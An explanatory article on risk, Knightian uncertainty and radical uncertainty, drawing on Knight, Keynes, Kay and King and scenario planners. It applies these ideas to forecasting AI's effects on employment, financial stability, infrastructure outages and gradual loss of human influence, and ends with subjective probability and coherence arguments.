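# Radical uncertainty and unprecedented shocks in forecasting the systemic effects of advanced AI

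## Risk, critical uncertainty and radical uncertainty defined

Radical uncertainty is a condition in which people cannot list all the outcomes that bear on a decision, and so cannot assign a complete set of probabilities to them. The idea developed in economics. It matters for forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because many of them concern systemic effects, which spread through connected institutions, markets or infrastructure and reach people who never used the AI system. Some also concern unprecedented shocks, which are sudden, large events of a kind that has not happened before. Economists, forecasters and planners disagree about whether anyone can give such a shock a meaningful probability, and did so in other fields long before AI became a concern.

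Risk, in the strict sense, is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes and give them probabilities based on data or a tested model. A critical uncertainty is a known question that matters greatly to the future and whose answer is highly uncertain. Radical uncertainty exists when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The terms "risk" and "radical uncertainty" come from economists and "critical uncertainty" from scenario planners, and the three do not fit together neatly.

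### Knight and Keynes

Most later writers start from a distinction drawn by the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He was trying to explain profit. A firm can pool or insure a measurable loss and count it as an ordinary cost, so measurable losses cannot explain why some firms earn more than their costs and others less. Knight therefore held that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all".

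The seventh chapter of Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* distinguishes three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is calculation, which is enough to show that a perfect die has a one in six chance of landing on a six. The second is counting past cases. No one can tell whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer who covers a great many buildings can turn the losses into a steady charge. Knight called the third type "estimates", and his example is a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory. The manufacturer does some figuring and reaches a judgement, but there is no group of sufficiently similar cases from which anyone could count how often such judgements go wrong. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when the possible outcomes are known (the extension pays or it does not) but nobody can measure their odds.

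Knight made two concessions that people who borrow his distinction tend to leave out. First, he thought the boundary between risk and uncertainty was a matter of degree. Nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so a person with a loose enough idea of similarity can always form a class, such as all past factory extensions, and count the successes. Forecasters now routinely use such groups, which they call reference classes, but Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on one. Second, he granted that people, including the manufacturer, express their confidence in an opinion as so many successes in so many trials. When only a single case is at issue, he wrote, it makes no difference to their conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable.

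That second concession bears on a dispute over what Knight meant. In the policy brief *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay (2020) says that LeRoy and Singell rewrote history in a 1987 article, which argued that Knight took people to act as if they had subjective probabilities (numbers for how strongly a person believes something, usually tied to the odds at which they would bet). Kay is right that Knight drew the distinction plainly and built a theory of profit on it. But Knight's text gives LeRoy and Singell some support, because he never doubted that the manufacturer had a number in mind, even though he doubted that it measured anything.

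The best-known examples come from John Maynard Keynes. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) said that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and neither is the drawing of Victory bonds, which the British government chose by lot for repayment. He considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, or the position of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. He saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for any of these.

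Keynes's list mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A European war would either come or not, and the price of copper would be some number, so people in 1937 could state the possible outcomes and lacked only the odds. But they could not list everything that might make an invention obsolete, because that included inventions nobody had yet thought of, nor could they list the social arrangements possible in 1970. Keynes did not need this distinction, because unknown odds were enough for his argument about investment.

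Keynes was more interested in what people do when they must act anyway. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, accept current prices as a correct summary of future prospects, and copy the majority. Since these habits rest on so little, he expected them to break down suddenly and violently. On his account, a shock can come from the collapse of a shared opinion, without any new invention or disaster.

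### Kay and King's wider term

John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the subject in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They replace Knight's terms with a distinction between resolvable and radical uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if people can look up the answer, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, or represent the uncertainty with a known probability distribution, as with a roulette wheel. All other uncertainty is radical, and their examples include obscurity, ignorance, vagueness, ambiguity, ill-defined problems and missing information that may or may not turn up later.

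Kay and King distinguish radical uncertainty from "long tails", which are well-defined events whose small probability someone can estimate, like a long losing streak at roulette. They count "black swans", Nassim Taleb's name for surprises that no one could have anticipated, as examples of radical uncertainty, but most of what they have in mind is events that people can imagine but cannot assign a probability to.

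Kay had earlier tied the term more closely to the unimagined. *Radical uncertainty* (Kay, 2016), a short article about a previous book of King's, has a subtitle on the importance of "the things we do not know we do not know". The wide sense of 2020 puts Keynes's copper price in the same class as an event nobody has ever imagined, which is awkward for a forecaster because the two allow different responses. If an outcome has been identified but has no probability, people can still debate one, prepare for the outcome and watch for early signs of it. They can do none of this for an outcome nobody has conceived, though they can build up general reserves.

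Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, make a similar criticism of economics as a whole. They argue that both mainstream and dissenting economists concentrate on uncertainty about possibilities people have already imagined and can state, and neglect possibilities that people never imagine. It is clearer to use "Knightian uncertainty" when the possible outcomes can be listed but their odds cannot be measured, and "radical uncertainty" when the list is incomplete.

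Not every reader of Knight would accept even that assignment of names. Townsend et al. (2024), writing on entrepreneurship, take his "true uncertainty" to concern what is possible or impossible, which goes deeper than unmeasured odds. Knight did mention events so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call them errors of judgement, but in that passage he adds them to his list only "for completeness", and his worked examples are of the factory kind.

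### Critical uncertainties and the scenario planners

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, often given without a probability. Scenario planners usually start by listing the forces that might shape their field, then judge how much each one matters and how uncertain it is. The forces that rank high on both are called critical uncertainties. Two critical uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give four combinations, and each combination can become a scenario. The UK government built its AI scenarios from critical uncertainties.

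Kees van der Heijden, in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, gave a planner's reasons for leaving out probabilities. He argued that probability has meaning only for events in a set with known statistical characteristics, which people learn from observation (the weather) or from first principles (dice). Strategy mostly concerns issues that have not come up before. He said managers who have to give a probability for one of these use an analogy. They might reason that the Internet will become ubiquitous because people took to the telephone, or that Europe will adopt a common currency because it managed a common market. He judged the resulting numbers untestable, arbitrary and meaningless. Both forecasts turned out broadly right, which does not validate the method but suggests that "meaningless" is a little too strong a description of the analogies.

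Scenario planners also credit van der Heijden with an older division of uncertainty into risks, structural uncertainties and unknowables. Risks have enough precedent for people to estimate the odds. Structural uncertainties are events that people can explain through a chain of cause and effect, but they have no evidence of how likely those events are. Unknowables are events that nobody can imagine. The first and last categories are forerunners of risk and radical uncertainty, but structural uncertainty differs from critical uncertainty. It is close to Knightian uncertainty because it is defined by missing odds, and it can apply to trivial matters, whereas a critical uncertainty must be important.

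### Two questions and a judgement of importance

Risk, critical uncertainty and radical uncertainty differ mainly in whether anyone can list the possible outcomes and whether anyone can assign them probabilities based on data or a tested model.

| | Odds rest on data or a tested model | No measurable odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete list of outcomes** | Risk | Knightian uncertainty |
| **Incomplete list of outcomes** | No complete set of odds is possible | Radical uncertainty |

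A forecaster with an incomplete list can still hold back some probability for "something else", which raises mathematical problems of its own.

Critical uncertainty has no cell in this table because it is defined by how much the matter weighs for the planner. Whether a country will double its electricity supply in ten years may be critical for a firm that builds data centres but not for a poetry publisher. Most critical uncertainties belong in the Knightian cell, but some do not. In 1937, anyone could ask what the social system of 1970 would be, and the question mattered a good deal to owners of wealth, yet nobody could have listed the possible answers. A planner who reduces such a question to two alternatives makes it manageable but leaves out some of the possibilities.

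Risk, critical uncertainty and radical uncertainty are therefore not three points on a single scale of growing ignorance. Outcomes can also move between categories for reasons unrelated to their likelihood. Better records can turn a Knightian uncertainty into a risk. A new outcome leaves the unlisted class as soon as someone thinks of it, but this doesn't make it more probable.

Some economists reject the distinction between risk and Knightian uncertainty. Milton Friedman, whom Kay quotes, did not believe it was valid and thought that economists may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. If he was right, risk and Knightian uncertainty are not separate categories. But his claim covers only conceivable events, so it does not apply to radical uncertainty in the narrow sense, which concerns events outside that set.

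### Unprecedented and unimagined

An event can be unprecedented even if people have thoroughly imagined it. A worldwide nuclear war has never happened, but most adults can picture one. Van der Heijden uses it as an example of an event that is not impossible but that few organisations would include in their plans. Someone who thinks such a war unlikely understands the idea and doubts that it will happen. A person in 1850 had no concept of nuclear war, and this lack of a concept of the outcome is called unawareness.

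The coronavirus pandemic shows that people can foresee a kind of event without being able to assign it a usable probability. Before the outbreak, Kay and King wrote in their book that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay later said that people had widely anticipated a pandemic, but that it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. He denied that the pandemic was a black swan, like the invention of the wheel, or an extreme draw from a known distribution, like twenty heads in a row.

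His example is weaker than he thinks, because he has narrowed the event to one city and one month. Past pandemics give at least a rough basis for estimating how often one occurs somewhere in the world. He is still right that knowing the kind of event in advance did not let anyone predict where or when it would start, or what course it would take.

Events with precedents can also catch people out, so surprise is poor evidence that an event is unprecedented. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, note that the causes of the 2008 crash had many parallels with those of the Great Depression some eighty years earlier. They add that a planner who relies too heavily on the past will miss important events that have no precedent. An unprecedented shock may fall under Knightian uncertainty if somebody has described it, or under radical uncertainty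 if nobody has.

### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts often use the term deep uncertainty for cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how actions lead to results, the probabilities, or the values at stake. Unlike the definitions above, this one includes disagreement. A government can therefore face deep uncertainty even when two ministers each feel sure what a new technology will do to employment, if they expect opposite effects.

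Other writers use "deep uncertainty" more loosely. CERA (2025), a body for actuaries who specialise in business-wide risk, describes it as a state in which possible outcomes are "numerous and unknowable", which is nearly radical uncertainty. The same text reports that officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland moved in 2025 from a single base case to a range of distinct scenarios. This is a sensible response to disagreement over models and probabilities, but it is of limited help with unknowable outcomes, because people can only write scenarios they have thought of. Readers of AI papers therefore have to check which of the two senses of "deep uncertainty" the author intends.

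### An everyday example and four positions

The owner of a café that opened in 1985 kept records and knew roughly what share of the milk would sour each week, so spoilage was a risk. Most of the lunch trade came from a factory across the road. Whether the factory would stay open was a critical uncertainty, because the business depended on it and the owner knew the two possible outcomes but could not reliably estimate their odds. No café owner in 1985 had thought of customers ordering lunch by smartphone through a delivery platform, so the café's exposure to that change was radical uncertainty. An example of radical uncertainty has to come from the past, because any outcome we can name today is one we have already thought of.

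Writers take four positions on whether an unprecedented shock can have a meaningful probability. Defenders of subjective probability hold that a careful person can assign a probability to any event they can describe, and that a long run of such probabilities can be tested. Kay and King, following Knight and Keynes, reply that probabilities for unique events have no basis and make guesses look more precise than they are. Advocates of imprecise probability use a range of probabilities, or a set of probability distributions, and widen it when there is less evidence. Scenario planners and students of deep uncertainty work without probabilities and look for policies that would do acceptably well across many futures.

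## How the three classes apply to AI's effects on jobs, finance, infrastructure and government

Whether a probability is meaningful depends partly on what it is a probability of. Four effects come up repeatedly in writing about advanced AI: job displacement, financial instability, cascading infrastructure failures, and a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. Each includes some things people can count, at least one open question on which a great deal depends, and some outcomes nobody has described, so none of the four fits entirely in one class.

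### Attempts to list the effects

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the contents of 86 documents into 13 categories of risk, including the economy, democracy, governance, security and loss of control, and 50 sources of risk. The researchers selected these documents from 1,781 they found by searching academic databases for work on large-scale harm from AI models that can do many kinds of task. They used the definition of systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act, which covers large-scale harm to a whole society. In finance, the term usually means the collapse of a financial system through connected failures.

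The team described the literature without judging how plausible any of the risks were, and warned that a fast-moving technology may bring risks the list lacks. Their search also left out blogs and newspapers, so the list could not include dangers that scholars had not yet written about.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks by seven features, including whether someone intends the harm, whether it comes from one AI system or several interacting, and whether it follows directly or from an earlier effect. Analysts can try combinations of features that no existing category covers, though the features themselves come from harms people have already discussed.

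One experiment gives some idea of how much a long list of risks can miss. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, used language models to simulate participants, who worked out the consequences of four uses of AI, such as a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, in 30 runs per use. The researchers then showed seven senior specialists 85 of the resulting risks, covering the three most speculative uses, and the specialists added 19 more. The list of 85 was therefore incomplete, and there is no reason to think that the 19 additions completed it. Those additions may not have been new discoveries, since the specialists may have supplied risks already well known in their own fields.

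### Jobs

Economists have measured AI's effect on employment in more detail than its effects on finance, infrastructure and government, and they still disagree about it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's payroll records for American employers to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks. They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew about 6% after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

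Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse, with employment falling about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rising about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which matches the headline figure. The gap was 15% a year earlier on the same measure. Most of it comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and little from layoffs.

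*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at unemployment instead. It used the US government's household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. It compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer. The 2026 rate was 7.3%, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), and summer rates since 2022 had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Comparisons with older graduates and with young people without degrees produced similar results.

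Both results can be true. If a graduate fails to find a programming job and goes to work for an estate agent, employment falls in an exposed occupation and rises in a less exposed one. This widens the 19% gap, but the graduate is never counted as unemployed. Such moves probably do not explain the whole gap, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample was about 2% below its November 2022 level, while employment in every older group had grown.

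Neither team claims to have isolated the effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap shrinks when they control for education, that exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged somewhat before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work is the cause. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and unemployment in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work, and that it kept widening through mid-2026.

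The age pattern is less clear in European data. In the third quarter of 2026, French occupations with ten more percentage points of exposure to AI had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch than others in the same sector, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%. In France the shortfall was 14% for posts requiring less than a year's experience and 16% for posts requiring more than four, a difference too small to be statistically significant. This similarity does not fit well with the idea that AI mainly displaces beginners. However, slower growth in vacancies does not necessarily mean that jobs were lost, and two of these data sets could disagree simply because they measure different things.

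Counts of announced layoffs are the weakest evidence. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives that total for May 2023 to October 2026. It also gives monthly counts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which job cuts that employers blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. These swings probably reflect changes in employers' explanations rather than in the technology's effects. The counts also leave out posts that employers never filled.

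The most important unknown for jobs is how often AI will replace workers rather than make them more useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and stayed flat or rose where they use it as an aid. Nobody knows how that balance will shift as the systems improve. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough to have a detectable effect on graduates, and that later cohorts could suffer more if use keeps rising.

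Forecasters cannot list the possible outcomes for jobs that do not exist yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American census records to separate employment at firms that already existed in 1978 from employment at firms that entered later, and finds that each entering group kept about 80% of its initial employment. Statisticians can see losses early because they occur at existing firms, in named occupations, but many of the gains come from firms that nobody has founded yet. Most surveys and payroll panels miss such gains to some degree. Brynjolfsson's main sample contains only firms present throughout. The results hold when firms may enter and leave, but Brynjolfsson and his coauthors accept that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.

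### Finance

Central banks can measure AI-related borrowing. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers, the large technology firms that run the biggest data centres, would more than double their AI-related bond issues that year to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. This second figure is less certain because it includes leases, purchase agreements and guarantees whose eventual cost depends on future events.

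The critical uncertainty here is whether AI companies will earn enough, soon enough, to justify the investment. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, named late profits as a danger alongside disappointing ones. Timing matters to lenders because a company that will be rich in 2035 can still fail to repay a bond in 2030. People can state the main outcomes (enough profit, profit too late, too little profit) but cannot measure their odds. The earlier investment booms in railways and telecommunications offer a reference class, but it is small, and the estimated odds would depend largely on which cases an analyst chose.

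By contrast, markets can easily put a probability on an interest rate decision. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reported that traders were pricing in an 80% chance that the Bank would raise rates again the following month. That question has few possible answers and many precedents, and traders learn within weeks whether they were right. It is difficult to see what could support an equally well-founded probability for a collapse of AI shares that spreads to government bonds.

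The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators in the major economies. At a meeting in June 2026, its members worried that a combination of shocks could set off several vulnerabilities at once, according to FSB (2026). Ten separate vulnerabilities yield 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. That list is long but complete, so it does not yet amount to radical uncertainty. It becomes incomplete because nobody can see all the connections. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and supervisors cannot list the ways trouble might spread through links they do not know exist.

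### Infrastructure

A cascading failure starts in one part of a system and brings down others that depend on it. Past outages and present dependence can both be counted. A worldwide computer outage in July 2024 caused losses of about $5.4 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. In November 2026 the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for banks not to rely on a single provider, Milliken and Seers reported.

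FSB (2025) proposed indicators for tracking how financial institutions adopt AI, and examined their reliance on a few suppliers under three headings: how badly users need a supplier, how concentrated the market is, and how easily users could switch. Ease of switching probably matters most. An outage at a supplier is mainly a financial loss if the hospital or bank that uses it can carry on by other means for a week, but it becomes an emergency for patients or customers if it can't. An inventory of contracts will not show whether it can, because a fallback that works on paper may fail when thousands of customers need it at once.

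Attackers make the odds harder to estimate because they look for untried routes, and records of accidental faults are of limited use in predicting those. In August 2026 Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, warned the G20 governments about the effect of the most capable AI models on cyber risk and asked financial institutions to prepare to respond and recover (FSB, 2026).

Some failures also have no culprit or broken part. Chin draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which says that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can interact unexpectedly and cause a disaster, even when each component seems to work as intended. Engineers can list the ways each component might fail, but to list the interactions they would need to know which components will affect one another, and the operators in Perrow's cases learned that during the accident.

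### Government and human influence

The last effect, people's gradual loss of power over institutions, is the hardest to measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could end up with little power even if no AI seizes it. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to use fewer people, which weakens the pressure to look after them. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for instance when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence the law.

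Critics reply that people with capable and obedient AI systems would notice this happening and use those systems to stop it, and that they would still own property and vote. This is a good answer if the worry is that nobody would notice, but it is less convincing if everybody notices and any company or country would lose too much by holding back first, which is closer to what the paper describes. The disagreement is therefore about whether people could coordinate despite competition.

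Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their governments can live on revenue that requires little labour. Many have given their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was an established democracy before it found oil. Today's democracies may remain democratic, as Norway did, or AI may make states less dependent on their citizens than oil ever did. The comparison can't show which will happen.

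There is very little data on this effect. Goldman Sachs, drawing on a US Census Bureau survey, estimated in December 2026 that 25% of American business establishments used AI, but a firm can use AI heavily while people keep full control of it. Possible proxies include the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of public revenue that comes from taxing wages, and the number of official decisions that a person could still reverse. None of these measures influence itself. Safety tests at AI companies do not provide this data either. Chin notes that these tests typically cover weapons, cyber attacks and sudden loss of control, and he lists gradual loss of control as a separate risk.

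The critical uncertainty is whether people will keep some means of correcting institutions that no longer depend on their work. Anyone trying to list the possible end states is in the position of Keynes's wealth owners wondering about the society of 1970. People may also lose influence without any shock. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* describes systemic risks from AI as tending to build up over time, and a slow loss of influence might have no date on which anyone could check a forecast of it.

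### Why these effects are harder to forecast than capabilities

Someone who forecasts an AI system's score on a test can start from the scores of earlier systems. The test questions stay the same whatever anyone predicts, and researchers can run the test again. People who forecast systemic effects mostly lack these advantages, for four reasons.

Failures spread through shared models and suppliers. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage on a given day. If the outages are independent, the chance that all ten banks fail together is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten depend on one supplier and fail only when it fails, the chance is 1%. Each bank's record looks the same in both cases, so even a careful study of the banks one by one would not reveal the difference.

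In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines, hospitals and banks had separately made sensible decisions to buy the same protection, so their systems failed on the same day. AI did not cause the outage, but organisations that rely on one AI model face a similar risk. Their systems could all keep running but make the same error of judgement. If many investment firms ask similar models when to sell, they may all sell together. The FSB lists market correlations among the vulnerabilities it associates with AI.

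A second difficulty is feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause or sets off another effect. Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares, bought with $20 of its own money and $80 of loans, and its lender lets it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the shares fall by 4%, the fund has $96 of shares and $16 of its own money. It may now hold only $80 of shares, so it must sell $16, a sixth of what it has. If many funds do this, prices fall further and the funds must sell again. To forecast the total fall, a forecaster needs to know who has borrowed and how much, as well as the size of the first fall.

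AI shares went through a mild version of this in November 2026. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, and the Bank of England judged that some hedge funds had amplified the swings by cutting their borrowing, according to World Journal. Prices partly recovered, and there was little spillover into other markets. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes Bailey's August letter, in which he was less worried about borrowing alone than about its interaction with high valuations and with the growing investment of AI and technology companies in one another. The four effects can also feed back on each other. Chin gives the example of mass unemployment leading to political instability. That instability would in turn change how fast firms adopt AI.

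People also change their behaviour in response to forecasts. Suppose researchers announce that AI will leave many accountants unemployed. Some students choose other subjects, and fewer people look for accounting jobs. Unemployment among accountants may then stay low, which makes the forecast look wrong. Meanwhile, the number of young accountants falls, which makes a forecast of shrinking employment look right, even though the announcement caused part of the fall.

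Something like this may already be happening. Young Americans may be turning to trades that are less exposed to automation, according to Newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*. The article also cites a Pew Research Center finding that 73% of people under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up 12 points in two years. The evidence for the shift is thin, and the cost of university would also push people towards trades. But forecasts do now reach people as career advice. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) considers three models that project which occupations AI will affect. Employers can respond to forecasts too, by leaving a post empty because they expect software to do the work soon. Vacancy figures would then show an effect of AI before the software was doing any of the work.

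Finally, past data can be a poor guide after a structural break, when the way a system works changes and the old relationships no longer hold. Fairlie and Wu faced this problem when they needed a normal year to compare with 2026, because the pandemic had disrupted the labour market so badly that no single year was a safe choice. Graduate unemployment in 2026 was one percentage point higher than in the summer of 2022 but half a point lower than in 2024. Because the choice of base year determined whether unemployment appeared to have risen or fallen, they compared 2026 with all four preceding years.

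AI itself may be another break. Fairlie and Wu suggest that workplace use became widespread enough to matter only around 2026. If so, most of the earlier data describe a labour market that AI had barely affected, and a long series from that period is little help in forecasting the next one. Changes in measurement can also cause breaks. In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question about AI to cover use in any business function, so an increase across that date reflects both new users and the wider question.

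### An effect that changed class

The effect of generative AI on young workers' jobs has moved between classes. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people could list the possible outcomes (employers might hire fewer beginners, more, or about the same number), but they had no data on which to base the odds. This was Knightian uncertainty, and for a student choosing a degree it was also a critical uncertainty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented a gap in August 2025 and have tracked it since. Economists now measure and argue about its size in the ordinary way.

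The gap's future size has not moved nearly as far. The authors decline to extend the two readings, 15% and then 19%, in a straight line to 23% a year later, and the four mechanisms are good reasons not to. Measuring the present gap well helps somewhat in forming a probability about 2030, but it does not provide a tested model of how the gap develops.

A finding about individual workers comes closer to risk in the strict sense, because an insurer could begin to price a policy on such data, much as Knight's insurers did with fires. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 Americans who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than others to find new work, and were about ten percentage points more likely to still be without a job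 a year later. The bank found no significant difference before 2023.

However, a weakness of the method is that the official survey does not record whether people lost their jobs because of AI. The bank therefore gave each person a score based on their occupation's exposure, AI adoption in their sector and whether the employer had abolished the post, then treated the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. A different cut-off would have put different people in the group, so the frequency is real but depends partly on how the bank defined displacement by AI.

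Outcomes can move the other way. Graduate unemployment has followed a regular yearly pattern, so a forecaster could reasonably have treated next summer's rise as a measurable risk. If AI changes how employers recruit, past years are no longer a reliable guide, and the size of the rise becomes uncertain.

An event's class also depends on how broadly one describes it, as in Kay's example of a pandemic in Wuhan. A crash that begins because AI companies miss their revenue targets has no precedent, but forecasters can count past stock market crashes in general. The narrower description does, however, give a better idea of which companies and lenders would suffer.

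An event's class also depends on who classifies it. A cloud provider with years of logs may regard an outage in one of its data centres as a plain risk, while a hospital that rents the service, without access to those logs, faces Knightian uncertainty about the same event. Regulators could narrow that difference by making providers share their records. No one has such records for the gradual loss of human influence, and even people who see it as a danger would have trouble agreeing on what to record.

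## The case for assigning a probability to any event

Defenders of subjective probability think a forecaster can assign a probability to people losing control of their institutions to AI, even though no one has records of this happening. In their view, a probability measures how confident a person is, so anyone who understands the description of an event and has some opinion about whether it will happen can state one. Past frequencies should influence the number, and a person without them has to rely on weaker evidence.

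In *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the odds at which a person would act on it. He thought people make such bets all the time. Someone who walks to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached similar conclusions, treating a person's probability for an event as the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens.

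In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences between actions meet certain conditions chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities and picked the action whose results had the highest expected value to them. One condition is that someone who would prefer one action to another whether or not an event happens should also prefer it before finding out which is the case.

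Savage's approach supplies the strongest argument for the view, which is that people act on probabilities even when they decline to state them. Suppose a hospital can pay £10,000 a year for a backup AI supplier, which would save it £1 million if its main supplier failed. If the managers pay, they act as if the chance of failure is at least 1%. If they don't, they act as if it is at most 1%. A manager who thinks the chance is unknowable still has to choose. However, the choice shows only whether the managers act as if the chance is above or below 1%. Savage obtained an exact number by assuming that people could also rank their options at every other price.

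### The sure-loss argument

A person's probabilities also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a banker buys and sells tickets on whether AI shares will crash next year. She sets a price of 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if they crash, and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if they do not. A customer buys both for 0.9. One ticket must win, so the banker pays out 1 and loses 0.1 whether or not the shares crash. If her prices had added up to 1.1, the customer could have sold her both tickets and she would have lost the same amount.

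De Finetti proved that a person avoids every sure loss of this kind only if their prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. Philosophers call such prices coherent. The rules also cover events that depend on each other. If the banker gives a crash a probability of 0.4, and a bank failure a probability of 0.5 once a crash has happened, she must give a crash followed by a bank failure a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

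Suppose she sells a ticket on that combination for only 0.1. A customer can then sell her two tickets at her own prices. The first costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the bank fails, with a refund if there is no crash. The second is half a ticket on a crash, which costs 0.2 and pays 0.5. If there is no crash, she keeps the 0.1, gets her 0.5 back and loses the 0.2, for a net loss of 0.1. If there is a crash, any payout she owes on the bank's failure is matched by the one she collects, so she ends up with 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.1, the same loss as without a crash.

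People who never bet also have a reason to be coherent. De Finetti measured a forecast's error by the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The banker's probabilities of 0.3 for a crash and 0.6 for no crash have a total error of 0.85 if shares crash and 0.25 if they don't. If she had said 0.35 and 0.65, her total error would have been 0.845 or 0.245, which is lower in both cases.

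The argument assumes that a person will buy and sell at the same price. A banker who would pay at most 0.2 for the crash ticket and sell it for at least 0.4 can also avoid a sure loss, and advocates of imprecise probability begin their case with that gap between prices. A ticket also needs clear terms for deciding who wins. Nobody could settle a bet on "a loss of human influence", so a forecaster would have to bet on a proxy, such as workers' share of national income falling below 40% by 2040.

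### Counting years in which nothing happened

Coherence does not determine which probability to start from. One option is to use a base rate, the frequency of an event in some reference class. An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero, but few people would conclude that it is impossible. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that avoids assigning zero to such events. If an event has happened in s of the past n years, the rule puts its probability next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2), so an event that has never happened gets a probability of 1/(n + 2).

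The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance p of happening each year, and it initially treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of n event-free years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long record without the event favours low values of p. Averaging p with these probabilities as weights gives 1/(n + 2).

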